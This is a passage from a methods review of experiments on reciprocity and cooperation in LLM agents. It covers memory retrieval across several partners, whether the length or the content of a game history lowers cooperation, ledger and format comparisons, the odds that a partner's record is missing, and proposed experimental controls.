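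Newer models still often fail to work out the current state from a long chain of changes. In another test by Guo and colleagues, a log recorded 2,048 operations, many of which moved parcels or software files between 16 slots. The model had to name what was now in one of the slots. GPT-5.6 Sol was right in 9 of 40 cases and Claude Opus 4.8 in 18. Of Opus's other responses, 13 named something that had been in the slot earlier and 9 reached the length limit without an answer. Both models scored 40 out of 40 when the prompt listed the final contents of the slots, although that prompt was also much shorter.

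A partner's last move is much easier to find, because it is on a single line of the transcript. With four partners and a short record, it would be surprising if a recent reasoning model completely failed to retrieve it. Failed retrieval is a more plausible explanation if the record is very long, partners change names, or the agent has to infer a partner's current standing from many linked events.

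### Memory for group conversations

Many agents store parts of a conversation and search them when needed, rather than keeping the whole conversation in context. In *GroupMemBench*, Yang, Lai and colleagues (2026) tested how well this works when several people talk to an agent and to each other. They generated long workplace conversations and wrote questions whose answers could depend on who was asking.

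The best system, Hindsight, answered 46.0% of the questions correctly. On questions about decisions that had changed, it scored 17.8%, and no system scored above 27.1%. BM25, a simple keyword search that looks for messages sharing words with the question, scored 43.2% overall, higher than four of the five purpose-built memory systems.

These scores understate how well the systems would handle ordinary questions, because Yang and colleagues kept only questions that a search-based agent had already failed. Comparing the systems is more useful. Depending on the system, they failed to find the relevant message on 41% to 79% of the questions, and found it but failed to use it on 7% to 24%. When the right message was found, keyword search led to the most accurate answers on average, perhaps because it returns the original wording. Systems that rewrite messages as separate facts can lose who said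 them and which decision came later.

*SpeakerMem-R1* (Zheng, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes a memory system designed to avoid this loss. It keeps every message word for word with its speaker's name, along with records for each person and for the group. Each record lists separately who provided the information and whom it concerns, so "Alice thinks Bob agreed" isn't recorded as something Bob said. New entries link to old ones without replacing them.

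The gains depended on the language model. On GroupMemBench, the new memory system scored higher than keyword search with DeepSeek-V4-Flash (47.9% against 44.6%) but lower with GPT-5.6-luna (42.7% against 46.2%). On SocialMemBench, whose conversations fit in the context window, giving the model the whole conversation worked at least as well. It scored 69.4% and 71.3% with the two models, while the new system's best scores were 69.2% and 64.4%.

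A related weakness of assistants built for one person is that they can treat a bystander's words as their user's own. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) note this in *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others*, a review of 58 studies of what happens when other people become involved. They also note that the standard chat format has a single "user" role for all human input. The review included only studies that described a risk, so it can't show how often this happens. But it suggests that if Ash, Elm and Yew all write in the user role in an interleaved test, each message needs a clear name label.

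Although none of these benchmarks measures reciprocity, they show that an agent with a memory store may treat the wrong partner well because the store returned the wrong record. This mistake would look like a failure of the agent's judgement.

### Transcript, summary or ledger

An experimenter can give the agent its history in three main forms:

| Form | What the agent must do | What can go wrong before the choice |
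|---|---|---|
| Raw transcript | find the current partner's latest move among all the others | it retrieves an old move or another partner's |
| Summary written by the agent | decide what to note, then use its notes | it omits a move or credits it to the wrong partner |
| Ledger with one entry per partner | read the entry for the current partner | little, if the entries are correct |

*Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* includes a comparison that varies the format of the agent's memory while keeping the payoffs the same. With several partners, this comparison can separate the effects of the agent's memory from those of its disposition.

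A ledger removes the retrieval problem. An agent that treats Ash and Elm correctly with a ledger has shown that it can respond to a partner's record, but not that it can track partners from the context. The ledger is most useful alongside the raw transcript and the recall probe:

| Partner effect with transcript | Recall from transcript | Partner effect with ledger | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
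| Yes | good | yes | the agent tracks its partners and responds to their records |
| No | poor | yes | it would reciprocate but cannot find the record |
| No | good | yes | it can find the record but doesn't use it unless the prompt sets it out |
| No | good | no | it doesn't reciprocate, or follows a rule that the script cannot detect |

The bottom row also requires running the recall probe on a copy with the ledger, to check whether the agent can read it. Small models can fail to use information even when it is in the prompt. When Guo and colleagues added a reminder of the current value just before the question, Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy rose from 16.5% to 99.3%, but Llama 3.1 8B's rose only from 41.7% to 65.4%.

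The contents of the ledger can also shape the agent's strategy. If the ledger lists only each partner's last move, an agent that would otherwise wait for two defections in a row cannot do so. If it lists totals, the agent may simply respond to those. The ledger should therefore include the same number of past moves as the transcript.

When the agent writes a summary, the experimenter can check it against the transcript before looking at the agent's choices. If the agent recorded Ash as the defector instead of Yew and then defects against Ash, it has reciprocated correctly based on a false record.

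The best test format depends on how people will use the agent. If a company's purchasing agent keeps a separate file on each supplier, a test that gives it a ledger is a fair guide to how it will treat them. The same agent might mix up its suppliers if it had to rely on one long message thread.

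## Is it the length of the history or its content that changes the response?

An agent might return Ash's favour after three filler rounds but not after thirty. The longer delay could explain the difference, but the 27 extra rounds also lengthen the prompt and put Ash's move further from the end of it. If half the extra moves are defections, the agent also reads 13 or 14 more defections before it chooses. Adding partners can lengthen the record too.

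Any of these changes could weaken the response to Ash. The agent may perform worse on a longer text, fail to retrieve Ash's move, or stop trusting anyone after reading about so many defections.

### More history, less cooperation

The largest test of history length is the one in *The Memory Curse*. Seven open models, from Mistral-7B to GPT-OSS-120B, played against copies of themselves for up to 500 rounds. The researchers showed the agents the last 0, 1, 2, 3, 5, 10, 20, 40 or 80 rounds and ran each combination three times. They told the agents to maximise their long-run payoff and said that another round would follow with 99% probability. There were four games:

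- the prisoner's dilemma
- a public goods game with three players
- the traveler's dilemma, in which two players each claim between 2 and 5 points and both receive the lower claim, with a bonus of 2 for whoever made it and a penalty of 2 for the other (claiming 5 counts as cooperation)
- a trust game, in which both players earn 10 points if they cooperate and 4 if they defect, but only one of them can gain by defecting alone

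In 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game, cooperation was 3 to 85 percentage points lower when the agents could see 80 past rounds than when they could see two. In the other ten, cooperation stayed at or above 90% whenever the agents could see at least two rounds. The table shows the percentage of cooperative moves in the prisoner's dilemma. In every row except the second, the models wrote out their reasoning before choosing a move.

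| Model | 1 round visible | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 99.1 | 92.1 | 84.9 | 36.2 | 23.4 | 16.7 | 20.6 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, no reasoning | 99.1 | 96.8 | 95.4 | 85.4 | 58.9 | 71.4 | 25.3 |
| Mistral-7B | 100.0 | 96.9 | 96.9 | 93.6 | 95.5 | 94.3 | 85.3 |
| Each of the other five | 100 | 100 | 100 | 99.9 or 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

With reasoning, most of GPT-OSS-20B's fall happened between three and five visible rounds. Each round was one short line, so the two extra rounds added perhaps 40 tokens, which is unlikely to have made the text too long for the model.

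The five models in the bottom row are also evidence against the idea that length alone lowers cooperation. Their histories also grew to 80 rounds but contained almost no defections, and cooperation did not fall. In the trust game, where the histories were just as long but full of defections, four of the same five models cooperated in less than 10% of rounds. The payoffs also differed between the two games, so this comparison is only suggestive.

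A longer history can reduce cooperation even if the agent's strategy stays the same. Suppose an agent defects whenever it can see a defection by its partner, and the partner defects at random in 1% of rounds. The agent cooperates if its partner cooperated in all H visible rounds, which has a probability of 0.99^H. That is 98% for two rounds, 90% for ten and 45% for 80. Cooperation falls because each defection stays visible for more rounds.

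The researchers also let agents with different history lengths play together. In the public goods game, one GPT-OSS-20B agent that saw two rounds cooperated 37.7% of the time, while its two companions, which saw 80, cooperated 5.0% of the time. All three played in the same game, so a difference in what had happened cannot explain the gap. But the companions saw both more text and more old defections. The gap was also smaller for Gemma and the two Llama models, at about 5 percentage points or less.

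### Eighty rounds, mostly invented

To separate content from length, the researchers kept 80 rounds visible in the trust game but replaced all but the most recent rounds with invented ones in which both players had cooperated. The next table compares this altered history with ordinary histories of 80 and two rounds.

| Model | 80 real rounds | 78 invented, 2 real | 2 real rounds only |
|---|---|---|---|
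| Gemma-3-12B | 9.5% | 84.0% | 51.2% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 3.4% | 36.3% | 28.7% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 6.9% | 97.4% | 50.8% |
| Llama-4-Scout-17B | 2.2% | 87.9% | 45.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 34.8% | 45.4% | 37.8% |

The first two columns have the same number of rounds, so length alone cannot explain the low cooperation in the first column. The researchers conclude that the content of the history causes it, not its length.

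The last column makes this less clear-cut. All five models cooperated more there than they did with two real rounds and nothing else, by 8 to 47 points. If the invented rounds had only removed harmful content, cooperation should have returned to roughly the two-round level, so the invented cooperation itself encouraged the agents to cooperate.

The experiment can't separate several possible explanations. An agent that responds to the overall tally would cooperate more, and so would a persistent one, because the invented rounds showed the agent itself cooperating too. An agent might also reasonably trust a partner with such a good record. Echoing can't be the direct cause, because the real rounds came last, but it could sustain cooperation once the agent's increased cooperation had made those rounds more cooperative.

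Recent rounds evidently had more influence than old ones. When half of the 80 rounds were invented, at least half of the moves Gemma saw were cooperative, but it cooperated only 11% of the time, so the agents were not simply matching the proportion of cooperative moves in the history.

### Can length still matter?

The invented records show that the content of the history changes the response even when its length is fixed. The researchers never lengthened a prompt with neutral text, so they can't rule out that length also has an effect.

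Mistral's results suggest that something besides the number of defections may matter. Mistral cooperated 38.3% of the time with a history of 40 real rounds, but only 28.5% of the time when 40 invented cooperative rounds came before them. With 20 real rounds, cooperation fell from 37.6% to 29.8% when 60 invented rounds were added. If content were all that mattered, the added cooperative rounds should have raised cooperation. The extra length may have lowered it, or Mistral may have defected more because the partner's reliable cooperation made it look safe to exploit.

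The researchers ran a better-matched control in the traveler's dilemma with the same five models. It had two versions, each with 78 invented rounds and two real ones. In the first, every invented round was cooperative, while the second mixed in defections in proportions based on real play. GPT-OSS-20B's cooperation rate was 41.8% in the first version and 3.1% in the second, and Mistral's fell from 52.4% to 28.8%. Since both records were equally long and artificial, this is good evidence that visible defections reduced cooperation in these two models. Gemma's rate hardly changed (99.0% and 94.5%), and the Llama models almost always cooperated in both versions. The researchers did not run either control in the prisoner's dilemma.

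Separate evidence suggests that length can matter. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) reports tests of five models on mathematics, question answering and coding. Performance fell by 13.9% to 85% as inputs grew, even though the models could retrieve all the relevant information. It fell even when the added text was blank space, and a similar drop occurred when the evidence came immediately before the question.

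Unlike those tasks, choosing whether to return a favour has no right answer. The histories in *The Memory Curse* were also short by current standards. At about 20 tokens per line, 80 rounds take up roughly 1,600 tokens. An agent whose partners exchange long messages could easily read a hundred times as much, and the trust game results are little help in predicting how it would respond.

The main limitation for this topic is that every agent kept the same co-players throughout and was told so in its prompt. The results are also overall cooperation rates, which can't show whether the agents' responses to favours and defections became more similar as the history grew.

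### Reasoning makes the fall steeper

The researchers repeated all the games with prompts that asked for a move and no explanation. Averaging their published figures over the 28 combinations gives the following rates:

| | 2 rounds visible | 80 rounds visible | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| With written reasoning | 77% | 50% | 27 points |
| Without written reasoning | 75% | 60% | 15 points |

Reasoning therefore made the average fall steeper, but cooperation also fell without it. The paper emphasises the game in which each model was most affected. For Llama-3.3-70B this was the trust game, where, when shown 80 rounds, it cooperated 100% of the time without reasoning and 6.9% with it. In the prisoner's dilemma, GPT-OSS-20B reached a similar level of cooperation with and without reasoning, but much sooner with it.

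When run without reasoning, Gemma cooperated 79% of the time in the public goods game with a three-round history, but never at any other history length. Several other models' three-round figures also differ noticeably from those at neighbouring lengths and are close to the figures with reasoning. Some of these runs may have used the wrong prompt.

The researchers suggest that models list past defections in their written reasoning, which makes retaliation easier to justify. As histories grew from two rounds to 80, words about cooperation became 57% less frequent in GPT-OSS-20B's reasoning, and words about risk and betrayal became slightly less frequent. The model apparently wrote less about what cooperation could achieve rather than becoming more suspicious.

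The researchers then trained Mistral on examples of forward-looking reasoning from the public goods game. When it could see 80 rounds of history, its cooperation rose from 85% to 100% in the prisoner's dilemma and from 35% to 100% in the trust game. They chose the examples for their style of reasoning, but 98% of the examples in that style ended in cooperation, so the training may just have taught Mistral to cooperate. An agent that always cooperates with a copy of itself may have lost the ability to respond to a defector, and these games would not show that loss.

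### Showing people more rounds

People can also cooperate less when they see more of the past, even if the text stays very short. In *Limited memory optimizes cooperation in social dilemma experiments*, 368 students anonymously played 150 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma in groups of eight, with a new random pairing each round. They saw only their last 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4 rounds with their current partner.

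In the second half of the experiment, cooperation peaked at about 60% among students who saw two rounds. This was significantly higher than among those who saw none or four. The paper does not report a significant difference from one or three rounds, so the exact position of the peak is uncertain.

Longer records had opposite effects on different pairs. Students who had only cooperated with each other were less likely to defect when they could see more rounds of that cooperation. But pairs who could see only defection found it harder to start cooperating again when they saw two or more rounds instead of one. A defection in the record also lowered cooperation more than a cooperative move raised it. A longer record can therefore reduce cooperation without overloading anyone. *The Memory Curse* cites this experiment as evidence that historical noise overwhelms people, but participants saw at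 most four rounds.

The computer selected the history by partner, so play with other people never pushed the current partner's record out of view, which is useful for tests with several partners. Between 70% and 80% of the students mostly followed a rule of cooperating with partners who had cooperated more than half the time, and the researchers found no significant effect of indirect reciprocity on these students' choices.

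### A crowd of agents with longer memories

In *How Memory Can Affect Collective and Cooperative Behaviors*, Hishiki, Arita and Suzuki (2026) also kept a separate history for each partner. They simulated 100 agents running on Gemini 2.0 Flash, which moved around a two-dimensional plane and played the prisoner's dilemma with nearby agents. Each agent saw its neighbours' current moves and up to three past interactions with each of them.

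| Past interactions shown per neighbour | Cooperation, agents with assigned personalities | Cooperation, no personalities |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89.9% | 96.2% |
| 1 | 26.0% | 83.4% |
| 2 | 13.9% | 75.0% |
| 3 | 7.8% | 50.9% |

Remembering one interaction lowered cooperation by 64 points when the agents had personalities, but by only 13 when they did not. So the same amount of history can have very different effects depending on the rest of the prompt.

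Hishiki and colleagues attribute the decline to how Gemini interprets memories. They scored the emotional tone of sentences about the past in the agents' reasoning from −1 to +1. The average fell from +0.60 with no history to −0.24 with a history of three interactions. A similar shift appeared within the first 30 of the 500 steps, and they take this as evidence that it comes from the model rather than the state of the group. But half of the agents began as defectors, so the early records already contained many defections, and the negative tone may have described them accurately.

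As in the network games, each agent played the same move against all its neighbours, so it could not treat Ash differently from Elm even when it had partner-specific histories.

### The same history in a different format

Changing the length of a history often changes its format too, for example when an experimenter replaces a long transcript with a summary. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* compared formats by presenting ten-round histories of the prisoner's dilemma as a table or as a narrative, with or without summary statistics such as cooperation rates. Most changes in cooperation were below 10 points.

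*The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (Ye, Cao and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by the same team, gives figures for four models. The table shows the largest difference in cooperation between any two formats when two copies of a model played each other. For comparison, it also shows the effect of changing the format of the agent's persona, a short description of the agent as strategic and payoff-maximising.

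| Model | Format of the history | Format of the persona |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 6.2 points | 75.2 points |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.7 points | 77.7 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 13.8 points | 36.0 points |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 1.0 point | 7.7 points |

Only GPT-5.2's response to the history format was statistically significant. Gemini's was larger but too variable to distinguish from chance in 30 runs per format.

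Despite these small effects, format could still matter in a test with several partners. The history tests used the persona written as plain prose, with which GPT-5.2 cooperated 98.2% of the time, so its histories contained few defections that a format could obscure. The tests also had only one partner. With several, a table with a column of names could make it much easier to find Ash's last move among everyone else's, and an experimenter who used the table only for long histories might underestimate the effect of length.

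### When the partner's record disappears

Many prompts show only the last few rounds of play with anyone. If the current partner's last move is older than that, no agent can respond to it, however good its memory. None of these studies calculates how often this would happen in an interleaved test, but it is easy to work out. If the agent meets one of K partners at random in each round and the prompt shows the last H rounds, the probability that the current partner appears in none of them is

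P(record missing) = (1 − 1/K)^H

| Number of partners | Last 3 rounds shown | Last 10 shown | Last 20 shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12.5% | 0.1% | less than 0.1% |
| 4 | 42.2% | 5.6% | 0.3% |
| 8 | 67.0% | 26.3% | 6.9% |

With eight partners and ten visible rounds, about a quarter of the choices provide no information about direct reciprocity because the agent cannot see any of its current partner's earlier moves. A tit-for-tat agent that treats such a partner as new cooperates after all of its partners' cooperative moves and after 26% of their defections. Its partner effect is 0.74 instead of 1, and it looks forgiving only because some defections are no longer visible to it.

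Alternatively, when the current partner's record is missing, the agent may fall back on the latest move it can see, which would look like confusing two partners. Conflict trials exclude rounds in which the agent has just met the same partner, so the latest of the H visible rounds never contains that partner's record. The probability that the record is missing on these trials is therefore (1 − 1/K)^(H−1), or 30% with eight partners and ten visible rounds. The estimated crosstalk rate γ would then be 0.30, even though the agent never confused two records it could see.

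To keep the proportion of missing records below 1%, the prompt would have to show 17 rounds with four partners and 35 with eight. A fixed rotation is safer if H is at least K, since the visible rounds then always include every partner. If H is smaller than K, the record is always missing. Selecting the history by partner also prevents missing records but, like a ledger, it finds the right record for the agent.

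### Controls for length and content

A longer history usually adds both length and content, and neutral padding can separate their effects. In the following design, the short record has 8 rounds and the long one has 40. The padding is unrelated text with as many tokens as the 32 rounds missing from the short record.

| Prompt | Total length | Rounds of play | Ash's last move |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Short record | short | 8 | near the end |
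| B. Padding, then short record | long | 8 | near the end |
| C. Short record, then padding | long | 8 | far from the end |
| D. Long record | long | 40 | near the end |
| E. Long record | long | 40 | far from the end |

In each version, the experimenter decides Ash's last move by coin toss and measures how much that move changes the agent's choice. A smaller effect in B than in A suggests that length matters. A smaller effect in C than in B suggests that distance matters, and a smaller one in D than in B suggests that the additional play does. The difference between D and E shows whether distance matters when other moves fill the gap.

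A sound test also needs these controls:

- *Equal token counts.* The experimenter should count tokens with the tested model's own tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens.
- *Equal numbers of defections.* A 40-round record with 4 defections has the same number as an 8-round record with 4, but a much smaller share. With 20, the share is the same but the number is five times as large. Running both versions shows whether the number or the share matters. Within each version, an opposite change elsewhere in the record should balance Ash's coin toss.
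- *Varied position.* Ash's last move should appear early, in the middle and late in the record equally often, and so should Elm's.
- *Fixed format.* The layout, names and summary statistics should be the same at every length.
- *Reasoning on and off.* The experimenter should report both. Written reasoning also puts new text between the record and the choice, so its length is worth recording.
- *A visible record.* Before analysing a choice, the experimenter should search the exact prompt that the model received for the current partner's last move. Trials where it is missing belong in a separate group. Simply dropping them would remove the longest delays, and the remaining trials with eight partners would then have shorter delays than the experimenter intended.
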